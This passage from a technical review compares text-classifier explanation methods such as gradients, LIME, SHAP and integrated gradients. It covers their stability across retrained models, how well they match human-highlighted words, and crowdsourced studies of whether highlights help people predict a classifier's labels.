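A method that is good at finding a planted token can still be bad at dividing credit among the words of an ordinary review. The planted token can decide the label almost alone, while an ordinary review may express its opinion in twenty partly redundant words. On long film reviews, the gradient norm found planted clues in BERT with a precision of at least 0.87, but it did no better than random scores in Atanasova and colleagues' removal test, which also used BERT and long film reviews.

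These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of evidence. Planted clues are a good test for a developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a name, a rating or a stray header. They are much weaker evidence about why a classifier called an ordinary review negative. They also don't cover patterns that depend on several words together, such as the overlap between two sentences.

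### Retraining from another random seed

Nobody knows the right scores when the evidence is spread across a text, but researchers can check whether the scores stay similar when they should. One way is to retrain the model on the same data with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training, and compare the scores.

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) compared the top-scoring tokens from pairs of classifiers, using four models, including BERT and RoBERTa, and four datasets. The classifiers in each pair shared the same pretrained network but had different random starting weights in their classification layers. For each text that both classifiers labelled the same way, they took the top 25% of tokens from each classifier and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number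 in at least one. If each set has five tokens and they share four, the overlap is 4/6, or 67%.

They also replaced the classification layers of a trained classifier with random ones and compared its explanations before and after. The table gives the average overlap for both comparisons. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input.

| Method | Retrained classifier | Random classification layers |
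|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

The norm of the plain gradient highlighted much the same tokens across seeds and after the classification layers were made random. Its stability across seeds is therefore poor evidence that it reflects what those layers learned. However, the network beneath the random layers was not reset and may have kept much of what it had learned. KernelSHAP was about as stable across seeds but changed far more when the layers were made random.

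Scores can differ between models trained from different seeds even when the scoring method is faithful. If a review praises a film in several ways, one model may rely on "superb" and another on "moving", so faithful scores should differ. Zafar and colleagues suggest this redundancy as one cause of the differences.

A more recent experiment supports this explanation. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a model for each task with different seeds and explained them with layer-wise relevance propagation. They measured how well each copy's scores correlated with the other copies' average scores. When the name "John" marked one class and "James" the other, the scores were almost identical across copies, and nearly all the credit went to the name.

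They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the other class. The correlation for that class fell to about 0.7, because the text no longer contained a word that indicated it. On real texts, scores were more stable for separating astrophysics from number theory abstracts than for separating news from opinion in French articles. Loncour and colleagues think this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, though the two tasks also differ in language and length.

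Scoring larger units of text can make explanations more consistent across retrained models. In *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues used SHAP to score whole sentences of IMDB reviews. For 53% of the reviews, the highest-scoring quarter of sentences was exactly the same for two BERT classifiers trained from different seeds. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports that averaging a network's weights during training also made gradient scores more consistent across seeds.

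### Reruns and small edits

A plain gradient or leave-one-out score doesn't change between runs on the same classifier and text, apart from rounding. LIME's scores can change because each run draws new random samples. Mariotti and colleagues often saw scores differ between runs and note that the lasso can make this worse by keeping different words each time. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but doesn't reduce the sampling error, so it is better to rerun LIME a few times and increase the number of samples if the top words change.

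SHAP's sampled scores also vary between runs. In *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on the same texts. The overlap between runs was typically 5 to 22 percentage points higher for top sentences than for top tokens.

Small edits to the text can also change the scores. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) altered 5% of the words in each text and correlated the scores before and after, using four gradient-based methods on five models. Replacing letters with digits, which turned "intelligent" into "ln7311193n7", generally changed the scores more than using synonyms or adding typing errors such as "intelligegt". Integrated gradients were the steadiest method on BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, but SmoothGrad was steadier on GPT-2, and guided backpropagation, which ignores negative gradients,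 was steadiest on OPT.

The edits that changed the scores most also tended to reduce the classifier's accuracy. In those cases the explanation may have changed because the classifier was processing the text differently, which a faithful method ought to show. Marjanović and colleagues therefore suggest treating unstable scores as a warning that a prediction may be unreliable. A change in the scores is more suspicious if a harmless typing error barely changes the classifier's probabilities but gives a different word the highest score.

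## Comparing the scores with words people highlight

Plausibility tests check whether a method gives its highest scores to the words that people highlighted. They don't test the scores against the classifier's behaviour. Studies differ on whether gradient or masking methods match people's highlights more closely.

### What annotators marked

The e-SNLI dataset adds highlights to pairs of sentences. In one pair, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick." is followed by "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The annotator marked "holds a stick" and "empty-handed" as the reason the sentences contradict each other. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) reports that 6,325 annotators marked the words they found most important for explaining the correct label, on average about four per pair.

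Movie Reviews contains 2,000 long reviews, in which annotators marked phrases that support the positive or negative label. HateXplain contains 20,148 English social media posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, with some left undecided. It has word highlights only for hateful and offensive posts, so it can't be used to test explanations of why a classifier labelled a post normal.

Annotators often mark different words in the same text. Mihaila and colleagues measured their agreement with a coefficient called alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance. Alpha was 0.46 for the three annotators of their HateXplain sample, and 0.64 and 0.84 for two datasets that the team had annotated. Researchers must therefore decide how to combine the highlights. Some count a word if any annotator marked it, while Kamp and colleagues use the share of annotators who marked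 it.

### Measuring the match

Suppose a method gives these unsigned scores to a sentence from a negative review, and an annotator has marked "falls apart".

| The | plot | falls | apart | after | a | promising | start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

Average precision uses the whole ranking. If the annotator marked $H$ words and the method ranks them at positions $r_1 < r_2 < \ldots < r_H$, it is

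$$AP = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{h}{r_h}$$

"Apart" ranks first and "falls" ranks third, so the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. Researchers then take the mean over all texts.

Overlap and token F1 require a cut-off. Overlap is the number of words that both the method and the annotator selected, divided by the number that at least one of them selected. Token F1 combines precision, the share of the method's words that the annotator also selected, with recall, the share of the annotator's words that the method also selected.

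| Words shown | Overlap | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| apart | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| apart, promising | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| apart, promising, falls | 0.67 | 0.80 |

For a single text, F1 equals 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap), so F1 and overlap always rank selections in the same order. How many words are shown matters more. Here, showing two words gives a worse match than showing one or three.

Another measure, ROC-AUC, considers every pair of a marked and an unmarked word. It is the share of these pairs in which the marked word scores higher. The sentence has 2 × 6 = 12 such pairs, and only "falls" and "promising" are in the wrong order, so the ROC-AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random scores give an ROC-AUC of 0.5 on average. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It is similar to average precision and depends more on the top of the ranking than ROC-AUC does.

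Signed scores may have an advantage in these tests because the highlights cover only evidence for the label. The word "promising" is evidence against it, so a signed method could give it a score of −0.30, which would rank it last and raise the average precision to 1.

The results for random scores show how easy it is to match the highlighted words in each dataset by chance. These figures come from Atanasova and colleagues, who used e-SNLI, Movie Reviews and a set of tweets labelled by sentiment.

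| Dataset | Tokens per text | Highlighted tokens | Average precision of random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 27.4 | 5.3 | 0.297 |
| Movie Reviews | 834.9 | 56.2 | 0.079 |
| Tweets | 20.5 | 10.0 | 0.573 |

Annotators marked almost half of each tweet, so even random scores get a high average precision on the tweets. An average precision of 0.5 would be worse than random there, but good on e-SNLI and extraordinary on Movie Reviews.

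### Gradients ahead on BERT

Atanasova and colleagues compared the highlights with scores from six methods. Three were gradient methods, whose output they reduced to one number per token in two ways, with the L2 norm and with the mean. The other three were leave-one-out, Shapley sampling and LIME. The researchers always explained the correct label, even when the classifier had chosen another, because the annotators had justified the correct one. The table gives the average precision for BERT, averaged over five classifiers trained from different seeds.

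| Method | e-SNLI | Movie Reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 norm | 0.615 | 0.189 | 0.726 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.614 | 0.187 | 0.725 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.537 | 0.091 | 0.710 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.511 | 0.168 | 0.716 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.356 | 0.118 | 0.620 |
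| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.340 | 0.109 | 0.589 |
| Random scores | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |

Gradient times input with the L2 norm came first on all three datasets. On e-SNLI, it beat leave-one-out, the best masking method, by 0.087, but with the mean instead of the L2 norm, it did worse than every masking method. On the tweets, LIME came second, ahead of the plain gradient.

The plain gradient seems to be an exception to the rule that taking the mean gives poor results. On e-SNLI it scored 0.615 with the L2 norm and almost the same with the mean. This is probably because Atanasova and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the plain gradient's entries, which ranks tokens exactly as the L1 norm does. Guided backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLU activation functions, which BERT's layers don't use, so for BERT it should be the same as the plain gradient. Yet its mean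 scored only 0.340, close to random, which is what the rounding error left by layer normalisation would produce.

They also tested a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short patterns of neighbouring words, and an LSTM. The results for these older networks were less uniform.

| Method | CNN, e-SNLI | CNN, Movie Reviews | CNN, Tweets | LSTM, e-SNLI | LSTM, Movie Reviews | LSTM, Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
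| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.580 | 0.113 | 0.774 | 0.511 | 0.110 | 0.697 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.600 | 0.114 | 0.816 | 0.502 | 0.108 | 0.710 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.487 | 0.090 | 0.760 | 0.358 | 0.086 | 0.694 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.471 | 0.119 | 0.789 | 0.396 | 0.086 | 0.605 |
| LIME | 0.466 | 0.125 | 0.737 | 0.429 | 0.089 | 0.638 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.435 | 0.121 | 0.736 | 0.364 | 0.098 | 0.570 |

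A gradient method came first in eight of the nine combinations of network and dataset. The exception was the CNN on Movie Reviews, where LIME led with 0.125. Gradient times input with the mean was only 0.004 behind, a gap about the size of the variation between seeds.

In Atanasova and colleagues' results on the tweets, the CNN's best score for matching the highlights was 0.816 and BERT's was 0.774. This contradicts their claim that BERT always did so better than the CNN and the LSTM. They also suggest that better classifiers agree more with people, but on e-SNLI the LSTM classified more accurately than the CNN and matched the highlights less well.

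### Results that favour masking

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*. They fine-tuned BERT models to detect misogyny in English and Italian tweets, and compared the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SHAP and sampling-and-occlusion, which masks a word while varying the words around it. They recommend SHAP and sampling-and-occlusion, and call the gradient methods unreliable for this task.

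However, they had no highlights from annotators. They instead judged the explanations of a few texts against their own expectations, and left a study with annotators for later work. In one example, the classifier wrongly labelled "You are a smart woman" as misogynous. The first column of numbers shows how removing each word changed the probability of that label, and the other columns show the scores.

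| Word | Change after removal | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | SHAP | Sampling-and-occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | −0.001 | 0.11 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| are | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| a | 0.000 | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| smart | 0.008 | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| woman | −0.476 | 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

SHAP and sampling-and-occlusion clearly single out "woman", while the plain gradient scores "smart" almost as high. But all three rank "woman" first, so each would have perfect average precision if an annotator had marked only that word. In all four English texts that the classifier labeled misogynous, the plain gradient gave its highest score to the word, or piece of a word, whose removal lowered the probability most.

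The complaint about the plain gradient is mainly that its scores have no sign. The classifier called "Ann is in the kitchen" misogynous but not "David is in the kitchen". SHAP gave "David" a score of −0.29, which shows that the name pushed the prediction away from misogyny. The gradient gave every word a positive score, so a reader couldn't see this. The missing sign is a real disadvantage, but it is a separate issue from whether the gradient ranks words as people do.

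Kamp and colleagues provide better evidence for masking because they compared scores with the words people highlighted. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on e-SNLI and used test pairs that at least three people had annotated. They tested LIME, Partition SHAP, the plain gradient and integrated gradients, with and without multiplication by the input for the two gradient methods.

They first selected the same number of top-scoring words from every sentence pair. To measure agreement, they calculated the share of sources that selected each word, leaving out words that no source selected, and averaged these shares. For example, if one method selects "apart" and "promising" and another selects "apart" and "falls", the shares are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the agreement is 0.67.

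With a fixed number of words, the two masking methods agreed with people better than most gradient methods did, though the plain gradient also did well. The paper plots these results without printing the values, and its text is inconsistent about which methods agreed with people most. In one passage, both masking methods rank above all the gradient methods, while in another the plain gradient ranks above the masking methods.

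Kamp and colleagues then let the number of words vary. Their rule selects a word if its score is above the average for the text and higher than those of both neighbouring words. It selected 7.3 words on average for integrated gradients and 4.5 for Partition SHAP. Integrated gradients and gradient times input improved, and the methods that had done best with a fixed number of words lost their advantage.

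The improvement may be small. The only printed figures measure how well the methods agree with each other, not with people. The rule raised summed agreement by 0.02 for gradient times input and 0.01 for integrated gradients compared with always selecting four words. It brought no improvement over selecting more than five words.

### Hate speech and the 2026 results

In *ferret*, Attanasio and colleagues compared scores from a BERT classifier with the words people highlighted in ten HateXplain posts labelled as hate speech. The plain gradient matched the highlights best, and SHAP came second. The researchers behind the misogyny study preferred SHAP when they relied on their own judgement, and three of those four also worked on ferret. Ten posts are too few to establish this ranking, and the researchers present them only as a demonstration of the software.

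Mihaila and colleagues compared four other methods with their own, LIME-LLM, which fills gaps with fluent text. They used 50 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2 film reviews, HateXplain posts, and ungrammatical sentences from CoLA, in which annotators marked the words responsible for the error. The classifiers were BERT models and had labelled all the chosen texts correctly. Each cell gives the ROC-AUC followed by the PR-AUC.

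| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 / 0.425 | 0.627 / 0.485 | 0.598 / 0.457 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 / 0.483 | 0.579 / 0.491 | 0.540 / 0.402 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 / 0.455 | 0.521 / 0.415 | 0.544 / 0.393 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 / 0.299 | 0.480 / 0.312 | 0.391 / 0.261 |
| LIME | 0.510 / 0.366 | 0.336 / 0.234 | 0.255 / 0.210 |

LIME-LLM has the highest ROC-AUC on all three datasets, but integrated gradients have the highest PR-AUC on SST-2 and HateXplain. Integrated gradients therefore rank marked words at the very top more often, while LIME-LLM orders the rest of the words better.

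LIME-LLM's lead also depends on which language model writes the replacements. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, its ROC-AUC fell to 0.578 on SST-2 and 0.550 on HateXplain, both below integrated gradients. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, LIME-LLM stayed ahead on all three datasets, though by only 0.004 on CoLA.

The result for ordinary LIME on CoLA looks suspicious. Uninformative scores would give about 0.5, so 0.255 means LIME tended to rank the marked words below the others. This could happen if the scores were computed for the wrong class. Reversing the order would give 0.745, higher than any result in the table. All the CoLA sentences belong to one class, while the SST-2 texts are evenly split between two. If LIME always explained the same class, its errors on SST-2 would largely cancel out, which would fit its score of 0.510 there. The paper doesn't say which class LIME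 explained, so its figures are weak evidence against masking methods in general.

*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, by Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), compares two languages using HateXplain and BullySent, a set of about 6,500 posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each explanation method, penalizing it whenever that method's scores differed from the human highlights. The table gives the overlap, first for a fixed number of top-scoring words and then for all words scoring above a threshold.

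| Method | HateXplain, fixed number | HateXplain, threshold | BullySent, fixed number | BullySent, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Gradient times input | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

On HateXplain, LIME came last with both kinds of cut-off. On BullySent, it came first by a wide margin when the cut-off was a fixed number of words, but scored slightly below integrated gradients when the cut-off was a threshold.

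This reversal may not be real. In an appendix, Qureshi and colleagues write that attention had the highest overlap on both datasets and LIME the lowest, which contradicts their table for BullySent. The reported F1 for LIME with a threshold, 0.34, is also too high for an average overlap of 0.11, which limits the average F1 for the same selections to about 0.2. The two figures must come from different cut-offs or different ways of averaging.

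The researchers also used different models for the two languages, RoBERTa for English and XLM-RoBERTa for Hinglish, and set the weight of the penalty to 5 for HateXplain but only 0.05 for BullySent. Training therefore penalized the English classifiers much more heavily for scores that didn't match the highlights. Gradient methods may have benefited from this more than LIME did. The study doesn't report how well the scores matched without the penalty, so we can't tell how each method would do on an ordinary classifier.

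### Why the studies disagree

The way researchers reduce a gradient to one number has the largest measured effect. For BERT on e-SNLI, changing from the L2 norm to the mean lowered the average precision of gradient times input by 0.268, three times its lead over leave-one-out. Researchers who tested only the mean would have concluded that masking methods match people's highlights far better.

This also reconciles much of what Kamp and colleagues found with the earlier results. They took their scores from ferret, where gradient times input is signed and the plain gradient is not. As in the 2020 comparison, the plain gradient did well and gradient times input did badly. But the choice of reduction can't explain all the results, because the misogyny study criticised an unsigned gradient.

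The number of words shown affects overlap and F1, and Kamp and colleagues found that the choice of number could remove the masking methods' lead. But average precision has no cut-off, so that choice can't explain why gradients led in the 2020 comparison. It may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since a method can rank words well overall and still put the wrong ones in the first few places.

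Mihaila and colleagues argue that gradient methods fit sparse highlights better because they tend to concentrate credit on single words, while fluent rewriting tends to spread it over a phrase. This could account for the PR-AUC results on SST-2 and HateXplain, but LIME-LLM had the best PR-AUC on CoLA. Atanasova and colleagues also found gradients ahead on BERT for both e-SNLI, where annotators had marked words, and Movie Reviews, where they had marked phrases. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by comparing both types of highlight on the same texts.

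A selection rule can also make it impossible to match the whole phrases that people highlight. The rule Kamp and colleagues use never selects two neighbouring words. In "The plot falls apart after a promising start", it would select "apart" and "promising" but not "falls", although "falls" scores above average. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to mark phrases and suggest that later work should take this into account.

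Text length affects some methods more than others. With BERT, leave-one-out scored well above random on e-SNLI but barely above it on Movie Reviews (0.091 against 0.079), probably because long reviews are so redundant. Shapley sampling, which also removes many words at once, reached 0.168. But length doesn't explain why the studies disagree, because the results that favour masking come from short texts, and Atanasova and colleagues found that gradients did better on short texts.

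The type of network probably isn't the cause either. The misogyny researchers used BERT, as did Atanasova and colleagues, and DistilBERT is a smaller version of it. The masking methods differed more. Atanasova and colleagues estimated Shapley values from random samples and replaced words with zeros for leave-one-out, while Kamp and colleagues used Partition SHAP, which groups neighbouring words. Some of the masking methods' poor results in 2020 may therefore come from the random sampling and the zeros.

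The misogyny study also used a different idea of plausibility. It calls the high score for "woman" plausible because such classifiers were already known to often be biased against texts that mention women. An annotator looking for evidence of misogyny in "You are a smart woman" would find nothing to mark. An explanation can therefore match what an expert expects of a biased classifier without matching what people regard as evidence for the label. Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating these two kinds of match as the same.

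### What a match proves

A good match with the words people highlight doesn't show that a method is faithful to the classifier. A program that marked every word from a list of sentiment words would agree with many of the highlights in film reviews without ever running the classifier.

Basu and Chakraborty tested whether explanations that match human highlights more closely also tend to be more faithful. For GPT-2, DeepSeek-7B and Mistral-7B on e-SNLI, they selected the top 20% of tokens by attention weights or by gradient. For each text, they measured these tokens' overlap with the human highlights and their win rate against random words in a removal test, then correlated the two.

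| Model | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.016 | −0.018 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.016 | 0.012 |

None of the correlations differs significantly from zero. Each is based on 351 to 493 texts, which gives about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 or more, so a weaker relationship remains possible. The test did not include any masking methods.

Noise may also have hidden a relationship, because win rates are rough measures for short texts. GPT-2 is a poor test case too, because it got most of the sentence pairs wrong, so there was little reason to expect it to rely on the words that justify the correct label.

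These correlations compare texts explained by the same method, so they don't show whether methods that match people better are also more faithful on average. On e-SNLI, the two gradient methods that best matched people's highlights in the 2020 study also did best in its masking test. But on Movie Reviews, the gradient norm had more than twice the average precision of random scores and still did no better than random when the researchers masked words.

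Atanasova and colleagues also applied each method to networks with random weights. On e-SNLI, gradient times input with the L2 norm had an average precision of 0.624 for trained BERT and 0.254 for BERT with random weights, which is slightly below the result for random scores. The match with the words people highlighted therefore depended on what BERT had learned.

For the LSTM, much of the match between the scores and the highlighted words existed before training. The plain gradient scored 0.411 on e-SNLI with random weights and 0.502 after training. Leave-one-out scored only 0.358 on the trained LSTM, less than the plain gradient did on the untrained one. On Movie Reviews, training raised the plain gradient's average precision only from 0.106 to 0.108. Part of the match must therefore come from the network's structure or from properties of the words, such as their position in the text, rather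 than from how the trained classifier reaches its decisions.

Developers can also tune a method towards human judgement. Mihaila and colleagues refined the instructions for their language model using example texts with highlights, some of them generated by Claude, then tested the method on separate texts. This is a reasonable way to make explanations more plausible, but it is another reason not to treat LIME-LLM's match with human highlights as evidence of faithfulness.

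Results from Qureshi and colleagues also show that words can strongly affect a classifier even when annotators did not highlight them. On BullySent with a fixed number of words, gradient times input had the lowest overlap with the highlights, at 0.07, but removing its top words lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.68, more than for any other method. LIME had the highest overlap, at 0.27, and removing its top words lowered confidence by 0.41. Gradient times input was not necessarily more faithful, because each method had its own classifier and the study made no comparison with random words.

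Atanasova and colleagues measure agreement with people for a different reason. They assume that users will more easily understand explanations that are closer to human reasoning, but they do not test this with users.

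## Whether highlights help people predict the model

Someone who relies on a classifier needs to know what it will do. To test whether highlights help people predict this, researchers usually show participants a text with its highest-scoring words highlighted and ask them to give the label they think the classifier chose, even if they disagree with it.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested both whether explanations looked right to people and whether they helped people predict the model. Thirty-two trained students rated how well each explanation showed why the model reached its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7, and predicted the classifier's output on an edited version of the text. On film reviews, LIME had the highest average rating of the five methods tested, at 4.78. But higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. Raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated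 with anything from a 2.9 percentage point drop in accuracy to a 5.2 point rise.

### Guessing with the whole text in view

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) compares LIME, leave-one-out and a gradient score. The classifier, a small neural network with 512 hidden units, sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. Crowd workers saw each text with 10 or 20 words highlighted. Nguyen collected 8,100 answers from 445 workers on the reviews and 7,200 answers from 406 workers on the messages, and paid $0.03 per answer.

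The classifier had mislabelled many of the sampled texts, so a reader who ignored the highlights and always guessed the true label would have predicted its output correctly for 62% of the reviews and 69% of the messages. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for all texts and for the mislabelled texts alone, where such a reader would score zero.

| Highlights | Reviews, all | Reviews, misclassified | Messages, all | Messages, misclassified |
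|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 52.2 | 44.5 | 61.6 | 52.0 |
| LIME, 500 samples | 79.8 | 75.8 | 74.0 | 74.8 |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 85.1 | 79.7 | 76.1 | 68.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 86.8 | 80.5 | 74.4 | 72.5 |
| Gradient | 85.1 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 76.8 |

Leave-one-out, the gradient and LIME all beat random highlights easily, even on the classifier's mistakes. Leave-one-out did best on the reviews and the gradient did best on the messages, but Nguyen considers the differences between them and LIME with 5,000 samples small and inconsistent. The gradient score was a single signed derivative per word, which suggests that the network took one number per word as input instead of an embedding, so there was no vector to reduce to a score.

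The quality of the highlights did affect workers' accuracy. When Nguyen replaced two of the gradient's top ten words in each review with random ones, accuracy fell from 86% to 80%. With eight replaced, it fell to 65%.

Nguyen also deleted words in order of score and counted how many deletions it took to change the predicted class. On the reviews, it took 20% of the words with 500 LIME samples, 7% with 5,000, and 6% with leave-one-out or the gradient. Taking more LIME samples therefore cut deletions by two thirds but raised people's accuracy by only five points. For individual explanations, the deletion tests correlated at best moderately with people's accuracy.

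One message shows why the two tests can give different results. It plainly came from the atheism newsgroup, but the classifier predicted Christianity with high confidence. The highlighted words included "thank", "discussions" and "seminary", which were more common in the Christianity newsgroup. Removing a few of them changed the prediction, yet workers guessed "atheism". The highlights were faithful, but people without access to the training data couldn't interpret them. Nguyen suggests also showing the words that counted against the prediction, such as "atheists".

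A good score in this design is weak evidence that the highlights are faithful, because highlights that only signal the answer, like those in Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system, would also score well.

### Three uses for an explanation

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, gave people three tasks, each based on a different use of explanations. They used convolutional networks that classified Amazon reviews by sentiment and scientific abstracts by field. Crowd workers judged the reviews, while graduates and postgraduate students judged the abstracts. There were 488 participants in all.

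- **Revealing model behaviour.** Participants saw highlights from a good network and a worse one that had given the same answer, and chose the more reasonable network.
- **Justifying predictions.** Participants saw only the three highest-scoring words or phrases for a confident prediction, without the rest of the text, and guessed the class.
- **Investigating uncertain predictions.** Participants saw the predicted probabilities and the top evidence for and against an unsure prediction, and guessed the true class.

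A correct answer scored 1 if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not, and a wrong answer lost the same amount. Half the texts in each task were ones the networks had misclassified. The table gives average scores for seven of the nine methods.

| Method | Revealing, reviews | Revealing, abstracts | Justifying, reviews | Justifying, abstracts | Uncertain, reviews | Uncertain, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
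| LIME, words | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text, phrases | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

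No method helped people much to spot the worse network. On the Amazon reviews, none did significantly better than random highlights, and participants hardly agreed with one another.

LIME was best at justifying predictions, and it did nearly as well when the prediction was wrong. LRP and DeepLIFT, which pass relevance back through the network, did much worse. But Grad-CAM-Text, which uses the derivative with respect to the network's phrase detectors, came close to LIME on the reviews, so the difference between masking and gradients does not fully explain LIME's lead over LRP and DeepLIFT.

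For uncertain predictions, most scores were close to zero because explanations helped people confirm correct answers but rarely helped them correct wrong ones. LRP with phrases did best on the abstracts, sometimes because its evidence was unconvincing. For example, the network classified one computer science abstract as physics, and LRP's evidence for physics included "derive policy gradients". A participant recognised this phrase as computer science and confidently chose the right field. Unconvincing evidence helps only people who know the subject well enough to notice it.

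### When readers see only the top words

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, used 800 crowd workers to compare seven methods on BERT. They replaced all but the 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words a method ranked highest in each text with dots, and five workers guessed the label. The main experiment used 100 IMDB film reviews and 100 AG News articles, all of which BERT had classified correctly. Each method's score is a weighted average of the percentage of texts that the majority of workers labelled correctly, with more weight on the harder versions that show fewer words.

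| Method | Film reviews | News |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| Plain gradient | 79.5 | 72.9 |
| Attention, all layers | 78.5 | 76.9 |
| Attention, last layer | 66.9 | 72.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 53.5 | 68.1 |
| Gradient times input | 52.1 | 71.5 |
| Random words | 42.9 | 64.1 |
| LIME | 39.0 | 62.9 |

Integrated gradients came first on both datasets. Gradient times input, DeepLIFT and LIME were not significantly better than random words on both. When workers saw only five words, they recognised 74% of the film reviews from words chosen by integrated gradients and 30% from words chosen by LIME.

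The result for LIME differs sharply from those of the two earlier studies, possibly because of the settings. Lu and colleagues used Captum's defaults. If these gave LIME about 50 samples, the number KernelSHAP gets, its scores on a long review would have been mostly noise. LIME's top 40 words also overlapped with those of every other method by 28% to 30%, about the same as the 29% expected from choosing 40 words at random from a text of 140.

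They also note that LIME did best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are word-removal tests, but worst in tests with people. The word-removal scores came from a different study, which may have run LIME with other settings, so the comparison doesn't show that the two kinds of test give conflicting results for the same explanations.

Showing workers more words sometimes made them less accurate. With integrated gradients, they got 28 of the 100 film reviews right from a short list of words but not from a longer one. They recognised one review as negative from five words, including "problem", but not from 20. A longer list can include words that suggest the opposite sentiment, or neutral words that distract.

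In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues used texts that BERT had misclassified and counted a guess as correct if it matched the true label, so every guess counted as correct was a wrong prediction of BERT's output. On news texts, people shown five words chosen by integrated gradients guessed the true topic in 50% of cases, far more than with any other method.

### Scored sentences or scored words

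Isolated words lose their context, so highlighting whole sentences might help readers more. In *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues tested this with IMDB reviews and with Wikipedia articles that BERT had classified as promotional or neutral. One group saw 10% of each text highlighted as words, another saw 10% highlighted as sentences, and a third saw no highlights. Participants labelled the texts themselves instead of guessing BERT's answer, though the correct label was also BERT's answer more than 90% of the time.

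| Highlights | Accuracy, reviews | Accuracy, Wikipedia | Time for 50 reviews | Time for 50 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 62% | 35 min | 38 min |
| Words | 80% | 61% | 35 min | 52 min |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% | 35 min | 34 min |

People were more accurate with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words on both datasets, and they finished the long Wikipedia articles much faster. But neither difference in accuracy was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each participant labelled 50 texts, so judging by the number of answers, each group had only 12 to 15 people, and times varied widely within groups. On the film reviews, people did best with no highlights. These reviews were easy to judge, and highlights may have drawn attention away from the rest of the text.

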